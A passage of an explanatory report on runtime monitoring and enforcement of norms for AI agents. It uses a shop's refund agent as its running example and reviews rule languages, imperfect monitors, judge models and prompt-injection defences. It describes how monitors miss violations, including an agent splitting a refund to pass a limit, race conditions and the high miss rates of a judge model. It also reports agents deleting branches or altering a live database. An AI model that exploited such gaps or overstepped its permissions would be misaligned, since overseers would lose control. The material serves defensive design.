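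*AgentSpec* claims that its rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe programs, but they flagged 333 of 422, which is 79 per cent. The higher figure seems to leave out 58 programs in two categories where the rules flagged nothing. These programs turned out not to contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for, and the rate without them is 91 per cent. However, the researchers also judged another 58 programs, which the rules had flagged, to be harmless. Leaving those out as well gives 275 of 306, or just under 90 per cent.

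About one alarm in six in the programming test was false, even though every instruction was meant to be dangerous. The test included no ordinary work, so the false positive rate on such work is unknown. The robot test did include safe tasks, of which the robot completed 58.6 per cent without the rules and 54.3 per cent with them.

The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the programming agent. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle unless a rule requires a response from a person or another model.

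The results for human-written rules show that the language can express many kinds of restriction. They are weaker evidence of how well the rules handle unforeseen risks, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

*AgentSpec* rules mostly describe what an agent must not do. Another family of languages describes what it should do and when it should do something else instead. Researchers call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements they express. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out how a group that includes lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users can write them. The group starts with a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. It then finds something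 observable that can stand in for the principle, such as the person's assent, and connects this to something the agent can detect, such as a spoken yes. Their rules for a care robot include this one:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

The 24-hour norm fits this form well:

```
when ComplaintArrives then AnswerCustomer within 24 hours
unless managerDeciding then SendInterimReply within 24 hours
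```

A rule can have several "unless" clauses, and researchers disagree about how to read them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, give the following rule for a robot that guides patients through exercises:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
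- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask the patient what to do,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Suppose a patient finishes every repetition and hurts her knee. De Sanctis and colleagues follow *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), in which a later "unless" clause counts only if all the earlier ones are true. She did enough repetitions, so the first "unless" is false, and the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute. Calinescu and colleagues appear to apply the last true clause regardless of the others, in which case the robot would call the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say the robot's basic program should deal with severe problems. But a nurse reading the rule could easily expect the robot to call for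 help.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with explicit if-then-else statements. This seems right for the version the machine runs, because the programmer then has to write down what happens to the patient with the hurt knee.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine such rules on 750 randomly generated situations, and the system chose the expected response every time. They had worked out the expected responses from the same rules, using the same reading of "unless", so the test shows that the software follows the rules but could not have shown that a rule was wrong. Four academics who had published on this approach reviewed the rules. None was a patient or a nurse, which may affect whose interests the rules reflect.

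The checks took 76 milliseconds on average. The researchers also ran the exercise rule on a real robot, though without its time limits, which the prototype didn't yet support.

| | *AgentSpec* | SLEEC rules |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | What to prevent | What to do, and when to do something else |
| Exceptions | Extra predicates, such as "not a family member" | "Unless" clauses with their own responses |
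| Deadlines | Need an added clock event | Part of the language |
| Main evidence | Fewer dangerous actions in three sets of tests | Correct execution of nine rules in 750 simulated situations |

The shop's refund and email norms suit *AgentSpec*, since enforcing either one means stopping a tool call. The shop's answer norm suits a SLEEC rule.

### What gets lost in translation

Vague words are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose the shop's policy also promises "reasonable compensation" for inconvenience. An engineer could replace "reasonable" with a limit of 20 euros, which is easy to check but treats a teaspoon that arrives late and a ruined wedding present alike. A judge model could interpret the word case by case, but its decisions would be less predictable. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so compensation could be reasonable to a degree of 0.7. Someone still has to choose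 the degree at which the agent may pay, so the vagueness moves from the word to the threshold. A manager should set that threshold openly instead of leaving it to whoever writes the code.

Even a precise condition may be a poor substitute for what its writer meant. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, discuss a firefighting drone whose rules treat a temperature above 35 degrees as evidence of a nearby fire, which could be wrong on a hot day. The care robot of Calinescu and colleagues calls for help when it finds someone on the floor, but if the person doesn't assent, it must not call during the next four minutes. As written, the rule treats silence as refusal, so it also applies to someone who is unconscious.

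The shop's third norm has a similar weakness, because an automatic message saying "we have received your complaint" would make *answered* true within seconds. If the managers want a decision on the complaint, the formula has to refer to one.

Rules that are sensible on their own can also conflict. The care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but it must not call for a set period after a user falls and refuses help. If the alarm goes off a minute after the refusal, the robot can't follow both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has time to call before the two minutes are up. An exception for smoke alarms would be better, because the robot could then call immediately.

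*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the term "situational conflict" for rules that clash only in some circumstances. The shop's rules clash in this way when a customer who has lost access to her registered mailbox complains from a new address. The agent must answer her within 24 hours, but once it has read her record, it may not write to the new address. The shop could resolve this by having an employee verify the address first.

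Software can find many conflicts between rules before an agent is deployed. Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares rules in pairs and another that examines the whole set. The second can also detect rules that are too weak to prevent a known harm or so strict that the agent can't do its job. People have to list the harms and necessary functions beforehand, so neither tool can detect an exception nobody thought of.

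Missing exceptions and loopholes are therefore harder to find than conflicts. The courier who collects the broken coffee machine needs the customer's address, but the email norm has no exception for this. The agent could also exploit a loophole by splitting a 340-euro refund into two payments of 170 euros. Each is below the limit, so the first formula stays true and the gate lets both through. The managers presumably meant the limit to apply to the total for an order, so the rule should add up the payments.

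One policy from Kaptein and colleagues has a similar gap. It blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if the trace contains no human approval, but it doesn't require the approval to be for that action.

### Rules drafted by a model

A language model can turn a policy document into rules much faster than a team of lawyers and engineers, and the results for o1 suggest that many of its rules work. Its mistakes were of several kinds:

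- Some rules were too narrow. A rule to protect critical system files covered only the files and folders that the examples had named.
- Others were too broad. From a guideline about not pouring liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 produced a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.
- Some left out part of the original. A traffic law limited speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1 applied the limit only in the fast lane.
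- One was crude. The car stopped abruptly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, where the rule written by people adjusted its distance smoothly.

It is unclear how often o1's robot rules missed a hazard. *AgentSpec* gives 95.56 per cent as both the share of risky cases the rules stopped and their precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct. It also reports a recall of 70.96 per cent, and recall normally means the share of risky cases caught. The rules may therefore have missed either about 4 or about 29 per cent of hazards.

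Translating casual speech into rules carries a further risk, because the speaker may not have meant to state a rule. Dam and colleagues imagine a team leader who tells a programming agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours." A model converts this into a formal commitment, conditional on the agent submitting the pull request, a proposed change to the code. The leader's 24 hours began when she spoke. If the agent had submitted the change 20 hours earlier and the system counted from then, she would be in breach four hours after speaking. Their proposal is for future work, and they haven't yet measured how often such translations go wrong.

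A person who knows the policy should read every drafted rule before it takes effect, but a reader will miss errors like the ban on pouring if the code looks tidy. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done, and comparing the results with typical traces. The shop could add a few cases on each side of every rule: refunds of 199 and 201 euros, two payments of 170 euros for the same order, an approval for a different customer, and a complaint from a new address. The managers should decide the right answer to each case before they see what the rule does. These cases would expose the split refund before it cost the shop any money, though the rules will still need revision once the agent is in use.

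## What a monitor can see and how it detects violations

A monitor can enforce a norm only if it receives the facts the norm depends on. The shop's email norm forbids the refund agent from emailing outside addresses once it has read customer records, so the monitor has to observe both the reading and the sending. Engineers can collect four main kinds of observation.

| Observation | What it can show | What it leaves out |
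|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | The agent asked to refund 340 euros for a particular order | Whether the payment went through, and anything the agent did without the tool |
| Database state | Which refunds the shop has paid and which approvals it holds | Who made a change, and any action that changes nothing |
| Messages between agents | The refund agent gave a customer's address to another agent | What the other agent did with the address |
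| Written reasoning | What the model wrote about its plans before acting | Anything that influenced the model without appearing in the text |

A monitor that reads only the database can check the refund limit, because refunds and approvals leave entries there. It can't check the email norm, because reading a record normally doesn't change the database.

Dastani and colleagues note that a monitor needs some access to an agent's internal state to check norms about its deliberation, whereas it can check norms about the agent's conduct towards others by observing from outside. The shop's three norms all concern conduct. A norm against deliberately misleading customers would be harder to check because it depends partly on what the agent intended. In late 2026, developers treat a model's written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence, because a model can act on considerations it doesn't write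 down.

Other gaps come from how engineers connect a monitor to the agent. Ferrando's software can record tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but only if the agent uses the monitored version of the client program. When the agent delegates work to a remote agent, the software records the task and the status updates that come back, but not the remote agent's own steps. The monitor keeps events in order of arrival, so it will reject a refund that a manager has approved if the approval event arrives late.

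*A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* separates observers, which report events, from monitors, which evaluate those events. This lets the shop test its logs and its rules separately. Many designs ignore the resources that observation requires. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado proposes a monitor that has limited resources and selects which to deploy.

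### Traces that look the same

The theory of imperfect monitors describes precisely what missing observations do to a norm. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, define a monitor by the possibilities it leaves open. For each trace *r* that might occur, *m*(*r*) is the set of all traces that could have occurred, given what the monitor observed. An ideal monitor leaves only the actual trace in the set, so *m*(*r*) = {*r*}. If a monitor observes nothing, the set contains every possible trace. The monitor's verdict depends on this set:

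- If every trace in *m*(*r*) violates the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
- If every trace in *m*(*r*) complies, it reports compliance.
- If some violate the norm and others comply, it can't decide.

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real violation. A monitor is always sound if it never excludes the actual trace from the set of traces it considers possible, because it reports a violation only when every trace in that set is a violation. It can still miss violations. In practice, monitors do raise false alarms, either because their observations are wrong or because their designers make them guess when only some traces in the set are violations.

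Combining two monitors removes possibilities. A trace remains possible only if both monitors leave it open, so the combined set is the intersection of the two:

(*m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂)(*r*) = *m*₁(*r*) ∩ *m*₂(*r*)

Suppose one of the shop's logs shows whether the agent read a record during a complaint, and another shows whether it sent an outside email. Neither log alone is enough to enforce the email norm. The monitor also needs to know the order of the two events, because an agent that emailed a courier before opening a record has not broken the norm. The logs therefore need timestamps from synchronized clocks.

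Monitors in different places have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) studies systems such as roads for self-driving cars, where each monitor observes only its own stretch and has to share what it finds. Security rules may forbid collecting all the data in one place. If the refund agent passes a customer's address to a second agent with its own monitor, the first monitor must at least inform the second that the address came from a customer record.

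### A coarser norm

If nobody can improve a monitor's observations, the remaining option is to change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor as a list of yes-or-no questions about each state of the system. Two traces look the same to the monitor if the answers are the same at every step. A monitor is perfect for a norm if no compliant trace looks the same as a violating one.

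In their example, a car must travel at 60 mph on part of a ring road, and the only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80. A camera there can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It can't distinguish 60 from 70, so it can't enforce the 60 mph limit. It can enforce a limit of 70 instead. Drivers doing 70 then aren't fined, but neither is anyone who obeyed the original limit.

Alechina and colleagues give a general method for finding such a replacement. For a prohibition, the new norm takes effect only when the observations prove that the original norm's condition is true. It forbids only what the observations prove to be forbidden, and it ends as soon as the deadline might have passed. Every violation of the new norm is then also a violation of the original. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other replacement with this property lets the monitor detect more violations.

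The email norm shows what such a replacement can cost. Suppose that, to protect privacy, the shop's log keeps only the domain of each email address, the part after the @ sign. The customer's registered address is at mail.example. After reading her record, the agent might write to any of four people:

| Recipient | Original norm | Weaker norm: no email outside the shop's and the customer's domains | Stricter norm: no email outside the shop's domain |
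|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague at the shop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The customer at mail.example | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A stranger at mail.example | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A courier at courier.example | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The customer and the stranger look the same in this log, so any norm the shop can enforce with it must treat them alike. The method of Alechina and colleagues produces the weaker norm, which never penalises a permitted email but misses the email to the stranger. They intended the method for systems that punish violations, where an unjust penalty is the main worry. A shop that cares more about leaks might prefer the stricter norm, but in this case it blocks every reply to a customer, which makes the 24-hour norm impossible to keep.

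If the log showed outgoing emails but not the reading of records, the weaker norm would forbid nothing, because the log could never show that the ban had taken effect. The shop would have to ban all outside email or go without the norm.

Improving the logging is the better solution. The adapter that intercepts emails can compare the address with the registered one before removing it, and record "registered: yes" or "registered: no". The log then contains the information needed to check the norm, but not the address.

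Ferrando turns this idea into a test that engineers can apply before they remove anything from a log. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from trace τ, and let *b*(τ) be the correct answer to the question the norm asks. The observations are sufficient if, for any two traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

An exact monitor exists only if every two traces that look the same to it require the same answer. Otherwise, it will give both traces the same answer and be wrong about one of them. This condition also applies to order and timing. For example, when a rule requires an approval within the last six events, filtering out routine events makes an old approval look recent.

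Ferrando also tested what happens when the condition fails. An agent could send a report about a computer incident only after someone had approved a report on that incident. With complete observations, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests to send a report and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, the monitors allowed one unsafe report because they could not distinguish approval for one incident from approval for another. When the monitors received the reporting requests but not the approvals, they blocked both safe reports.

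Automating the test is harder. Bulling and colleagues show that deciding whether a monitor suffices for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the system grows. With three norms and a handful of log fields, an engineer can look for problematic pairs of traces by hand. Another approach is to infer hidden actions from their effects. A record marked "last opened at 09:01" would show that someone read it, though not necessarily that the agent did.

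### Rule checkers

Once the observations are sufficient, something has to turn them into a verdict. In the refund agent's trace, the agent tries to email a customer's record to a courier firm at 09:43. A rule checker would handle this as follows:

1. The adapter holds the email and passes the recipient's address and the order number to the checker.
2. The checker looks up two stored facts, the customer's registered address and whether the agent has read a record.
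3. It compares the recipient with the shop's domain and the registered address, and neither matches.
4. The agent has read a record and the address is an outside one, so the checker returns "reject".

Engineers can test a rule checker thoroughly because it is deterministic. Ferrando compared a monitor written in temporal logic with a separate Python program that checks the same rule. The two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts for the 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events. The monitor also handled 35 further cases around its time limits correctly. This shows that the monitor applied the rule correctly to short sequences.

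Rule checkers are also fast. On a laptop, a guarded tool call in Ferrando's system took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These monitors returned a verdict immediately, so the times did not include real checking. The *AgentSpec* rules did real checking and were still fast.

A fast checker can still make timing errors. Suppose the shop has improved its refund rule to add up all payments for an order, and the agent requests two refunds of 170 euros at the same moment. If the checker examines both requests before the payment system records either payment, both pass. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents violations assumes that the system finishes each check and the resulting payment before it starts the next check.

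Rule checkers are weakest at judging what text means. One of Ferrando's monitors detects leaked passwords by searching for a fixed piece of text that comes before a key. Ferrando describes this search as a stand-in for a real content rule, and it would miss a secret in any other form. Similarly, a rule can't easily determine whether an email to a courier reveals why the customer was unhappy, though it can check that the courier is the recipient.

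### Judge models

A judge model can read the text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic wanted to catch actions like those in its internal incident log, which included deleting repository branches after misreading an instruction and trying to alter a live database. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the mode would be standard on several plans.

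besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes a two-stage check, similar to the one for Anthropic's model outputs. The fast filter produces a single token, a word or part of a word, and designers have set it to block too much rather than too little. The slower check reasons before it decides. Users can also define which domains and storage locations count as internal and add their own rules and exceptions.

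Anthropic tested the filter alone and both stages together. gu-log (2026) gives the results:

| Test material | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In this test, it removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that were missed. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate for the two stages combined could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

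Auto mode did much worse on a harder test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers built 128 scenarios from four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting services. They varied how specific the instruction was, how far the damage could spread and how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled each action as permitted or forbidden, and people checked the labels. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 forbidden actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones (20 per cent).

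Auto mode blocked 19 per cent of forbidden actions and 20 per cent of permitted ones, so on these cases a block did not help predict whether an action was forbidden. Part of the problem was that only 160 actions reached the third tier of checks. The published rates imply that 51 of the forbidden actions that auto mode missed never reached that tier, so better judgement there would not have caught them.

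besthub.dev argues that the 81 per cent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the scenarios deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that neither figure can be carried over to the shop. A judge might easily stop the agent from emailing a whole customer list to a stranger. It would have more trouble with an email to an address one letter different from the registered one, which a rule checker would catch at once.

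The information a judge receives also limits what it can detect. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that the classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so instructions an attacker plants in a file or web page can't mislead it. In the shop, a judge with this restriction would know that the agent had opened a record but not what the record contained, so it couldn't tell whether an email repeated the customer's details. If the shop showed it the record, it could check, but text in the record might then influence its verdict.

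Running a judge model usually takes longer than checking a rule, and Anthropic says that each tool call uses a small number of extra tokens. Judge models also make systematic errors that favour some people or authors over others.

### ActGov

A hybrid detector uses a model to interpret text but leaves the decision to fixed rules. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, built one in which the model only extracts facts. To see where this helps, suppose the shop relaxes its email norm. After reading a record, the agent may now write to outside addresses if the message contains no customer data. The agent wants to ask the courier whether it collects on Saturdays. A system like ActGov would proceed in four steps:

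1. Ordinary code collects facts from the system, including that the action sends something outside, that the task allows email, and that the agent has read a record.
2. A model reads the message and fills in a form with fixed options, such as "contains customer data: yes or no".
3. Code combines these facts with "and", "or" and "not", for example into "possible leak".
4. Fixed rules check the result. The email goes out only if it is within the permissions for the task and breaks no rule.

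ActGov has three kinds of rules. Some limit each task to the tools and resources it needs, some apply to every task, and others require a further condition, such as approval, when the facts are uncertain. A language model drafts the rules before the system is deployed. A program called Z3 then searches all combinations of facts for one in which the rules would allow something a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules and Z3 searches again. Administrators review the final version.

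This search can prove that the rules meet the stated requirements for every combination of facts, but not that the facts are true. If the model labels an email "no customer data" when it describes the customer without naming her, the rules will let it through every time. An attacker could try to word a message to cause this mistake. Limiting the model to a few narrow questions should reduce the risk but doesn't remove it.

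Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and a newer collection of planted instructions, AgentDyn, in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones. The results on AgentDyn were:

| Model running the agent | Successful attacks, without and with ActGov | Tasks completed when there was no attack, without and with ActGov |
|---|---|---|
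| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |

For DeepSeek, successful attacks fell from about 24 to 2 out of 280, and completed ordinary tasks fell from 46 to 36 out of 60. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of the four models.

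Four competing defences did much worse on AgentDyn, where none let an agent complete more than 30 per cent of its ordinary tasks. But the comparison favours ActGov, because Zhang and colleagues refined its rules on half of the attack cases and tested all the systems on the other half. Each case paired a task with an attack, so the same task could appear in both halves. On AgentDojo, DeepSeek completed 82 per cent of its ordinary tasks with a competitor called Progent and 76 per cent with ActGov, and Progent let through fewer than 1 per cent of attacks.

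The rules also transferred badly. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but DeepSeek completed only 10 per cent of its ordinary tasks because the rules blocked almost anything they had not been written for. A shop that adopted such a system would have to refine the rules on its own complaints, and refine them again whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

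ActGov also assumes that the user's original request is trustworthy. In the shop, that request comes from a customer, who might be the attacker. The shop would have to treat its own instructions as the trusted request and the customer's complaint as outside material.

Zhang and colleagues expect short delays because Z3 runs in advance. Their tests measured completed tasks and successful attacks, not how long the model takes to extract the facts or how often it gets them wrong.

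### Monitors in different languages

The shop's norms need different detectors. Temporal logic suits the refund norm, while the relaxed email norm needs a model that reads text. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* addresses how to connect such monitors to the same agent. Ferrando gives each monitor its own version of the common event stream. Projection first selects the fields the monitor may receive, and abstraction then converts them into the form it needs.

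For a refund request, the temporal monitor might receive only two yes-or-no values, whether the refund is above 200 euros and whether it has been approved. The email monitor would receive the recipient and full text of each message, which the temporal monitor never gets. AgenticRV combines verdicts only after translating them into its common vocabulary. Engineers can therefore replace one monitor without rewriting the others, and the decisions stay the same as long as the replacement gives the same translated verdicts within the same time limits.

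Ferrando tested a temporal monitor and a content monitor on an agent that repairs computer systems. The temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair, and rejected reports marked as containing a secret. The content monitor checked each report's destination and searched its text for a secret key. Scripts drove the agent through seven situations, in which it made 34 tool calls. Six of those calls were unsafe.

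| Active monitors | Unsafe calls that went through (of 6) | Safe calls blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Content monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report that the script had wrongly marked as harmless. The content monitor caught both but missed one repair made without approval and another made with an outdated approval. Ferrando chose the situations to show that the monitors complement each other, so the pair's perfect score doesn't estimate how they would perform in ordinary use. In four further runs, a small language model chose the actions. These runs confirmed that the connection works with a model, but they are too few to give an error rate.

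Connecting a monitor still takes work. For the temporal monitor, Ferrando wrote 57 lines of code to convert events and 76 to connect the monitoring program. Ferrando also had to decide which facts to trust. The system can't derive these choices from a norm written in ordinary language.

### How many alarms are right

Even a monitor with much lower error rates than the rules Kekatos and colleagues tested can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 actions, 100 of which are violations, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

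| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are violations, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

(TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)).

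Catching more violations hardly changes this share, which would still be about 9 per cent with a true positive rate of 100 per cent. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share to about 49 per cent.

Anthropic's slower check is valuable for this reason, despite the violations it lets through. If 100 of 100,000 actions were violations, then at the rates Anthropic measured for overeager actions, the filter alone would raise about 8,500 false alarms, and only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be right. Using both stages would reduce the false alarms to about 400, with 83 correct alarms, so about 17 per cent would be right. The system would also miss 17 violations instead of 7.

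A second monitor can also help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the shop sends all 1,094 alarms to another monitor with the same error rates, and the two monitors make errors independently. About 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain. Two copies of the same judge model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be much smaller.

The shop can also apply the monitor to fewer actions. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 actions are refunds or outgoing emails, and all 100 violations are among them, a monitor that checks only those would raise 49 false alarms instead of 999. About two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. At three minutes per alarm, an employee could review them all in about seven hours instead of 55.

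## How violations are blocked, corrected or punished

After a monitor rejects the refund agent's request for 340 euros, the shop could shut the agent down, refuse only that request, explain the refusal, or ask a manager. It could also let the payment go out and penalise the agent later. Some of these responses can't enforce some norms.

### Monitors that can only halt a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of the simplest response, which is to terminate a program when its next step would break a rule. The monitor observes the program one step at a time and has no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way.

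Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, the rules that a finite trace can break beyond repair. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor judges one run at a time, so the rule has to be about single runs.
2. The program may stop at any moment. The monitor therefore can't let a run break the rule for a while in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

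The email norm meets all three conditions. One of Schneider's examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, is almost the same rule. Its monitor has two states, and reading a file moves it from "no file read" to "file read". In the second state, any attempt to send a message ends the run. The shop would only have to replace the file with a customer record and limit the ban to outside addresses.

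Suppose the managers also want the agent to send a confirmation email after every refund. A run that has just paid a refund doesn't satisfy this rule until the agent sends the email. Since the run could end before then, a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to block every refund.

The managers might also want no outside email to depend on what a customer's record contains. A monitor can't check this from one trace, because it depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different. Schneider notes that monitors can deal with such rules only by enforcing a stricter one. The email norm is roughly such a stricter rule, so it also stops harmless messages.

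Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. One is the 24-hour norm, because a monitor can block an email but can't keep the deadline from passing, and shutting the agent down after 24 hours only guarantees that the customer gets no answer. Halting the agent is also a crude way to enforce the refund limit, because it protects the 340 euros but leaves the complaint unanswered unless someone else takes it over.

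### Monitors that can edit a run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more powers. They treated a monitor as an editor between the program and the outside world, which receives the actions the program attempts and passes on the actions that take effect. They distinguished four kinds:

| Kind of monitor | What it can do | Example with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
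| Truncation automaton | End the run | Shuts the agent down at the 340-euro request |
| Suppression automaton | End the run or drop single actions | Drops the request and lets the agent continue |
| Insertion automaton | End the run or add actions | Sends the customer an interim reply when a clock event shows that 23 hours have passed |
| Edit automaton | All of the above | Holds the refund and releases it once a manager approves |

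An edit automaton can enforce the rule about confirmations by holding the refund until the agent has written the confirmation, then releasing both. If the agent never writes one, the refund does not take effect.

A monitor that edits actions could comply with every prohibition by dropping every action, so Ligatti and colleagues require it to be both sound and transparent. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

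Strict transparency requires the monitor to let each permitted action through before it considers the next one. A looser version allows the monitor to delay or reorder actions as long as the result is equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the strict version for interactive programs, which often need a result from one action before they can choose the next.

Most tool calls by current agents return a result that the agent uses in its next step, so an edit by the monitor that looks harmless can change what the agent does next. If the monitor holds a refund, for example, the payment tool can't report that it has paid, and the agent has no basis for writing that the money is on its way. The monitor would have to return something like "refund pending confirmation", and the agent would have to interpret it correctly.

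Ligatti and colleagues also list conditions under which any such monitor fails. The program may bypass the monitor to reach a device, or corrupt the monitor's code or data. The monitor may also be unable to produce the action a rule requires. For example, the shop's monitor could insert a request for approval, but only a manager can give it.

### Looking several steps ahead

Blocking a forbidden action at the last step can be too late. Suppose the shop wants the broken coffee machine back. The agent can either promise the customer that a courier will collect it or send her a label and ask her to post it. If it promises a collection, it then reads her address in her record and has to email the address to the courier, which the email norm forbids. The gate blocks the email and no data leaks, but the customer stays at home waiting for a courier who doesn't have her address.

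In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study how to avoid such dead ends. They define a guard as a function that takes the history of a run and returns the states the run may enter next. A good guard prevents all violations, allows all compliant behavior, and always leaves at least one way to continue.

The lookahead is the number of future steps the guard examines. One of their examples has the same shape as the coffee machine case, with two harmless steps that lead to an unavoidable violation and another path that is safe:

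- With a lookahead of two, the guard examines the promise and the reading of the record. Neither breaks a norm, so it allows the promise. One step later, it finds that the only way forward is the forbidden email, and the agent is stuck.
- With a lookahead of three, the guard already finds the email when the agent is about to make the promise. It blocks the promise, and the agent sends the label.

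No fixed lookahead is enough for every system. For some norms, the guard has to look as far ahead as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state. For simple prohibitions, Alechina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the shortest sufficient lookahead.

The same algorithm can also list in advance every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on that list. The shop, for example, could add "collection promised" to the list and look only one step ahead. Looking one step ahead is also enough if the agent can always stay in its current state without breaking a norm, but the refund agent can't do this for long because of its 24-hour limit.

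Obligations without a deadline remain a problem. If an agent must answer "eventually", a guard can guarantee an answer only by forcing the agent to give one by some particular moment. This in effect imposes a deadline that the managers never set, and it rules out runs in which the agent would have answered later and still complied.

These results all assume a complete, finite description of what the system can do, which nobody has for a large language model. The shop could still describe its own procedures, such as the stages of a return and the steps each promise commits it to. A guard based on that description would catch the courier promise, but not an unlisted promise that the agent invents.

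### Refusing a call and giving a reason

Refusing a tool call is the simplest intervention on current agents, and it corresponds to suppression. The gate blocks the call and returns an error. Without an explanation, the model has to infer what went wrong and may repeat the same call. Returning a reason, as *AgentSpec* rules can, gives the model information it can use to choose its next action.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this idea with a system called JevAct. It checks an agent's proposal when the agent is about to change a record or to give up and hand the case over. A check runs as follows:

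1. Ordinary code looks for violations in the tool records, for example in dates and amounts.
2. A small judge model answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the change. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less.
3. If the code finds a violation, or the answers don't satisfy the rule for that tool, the system discards the proposal and tells the agent what was wrong.
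4. The agent makes a new proposal. The feedback then disappears, so criticism doesn't build up in the conversation.

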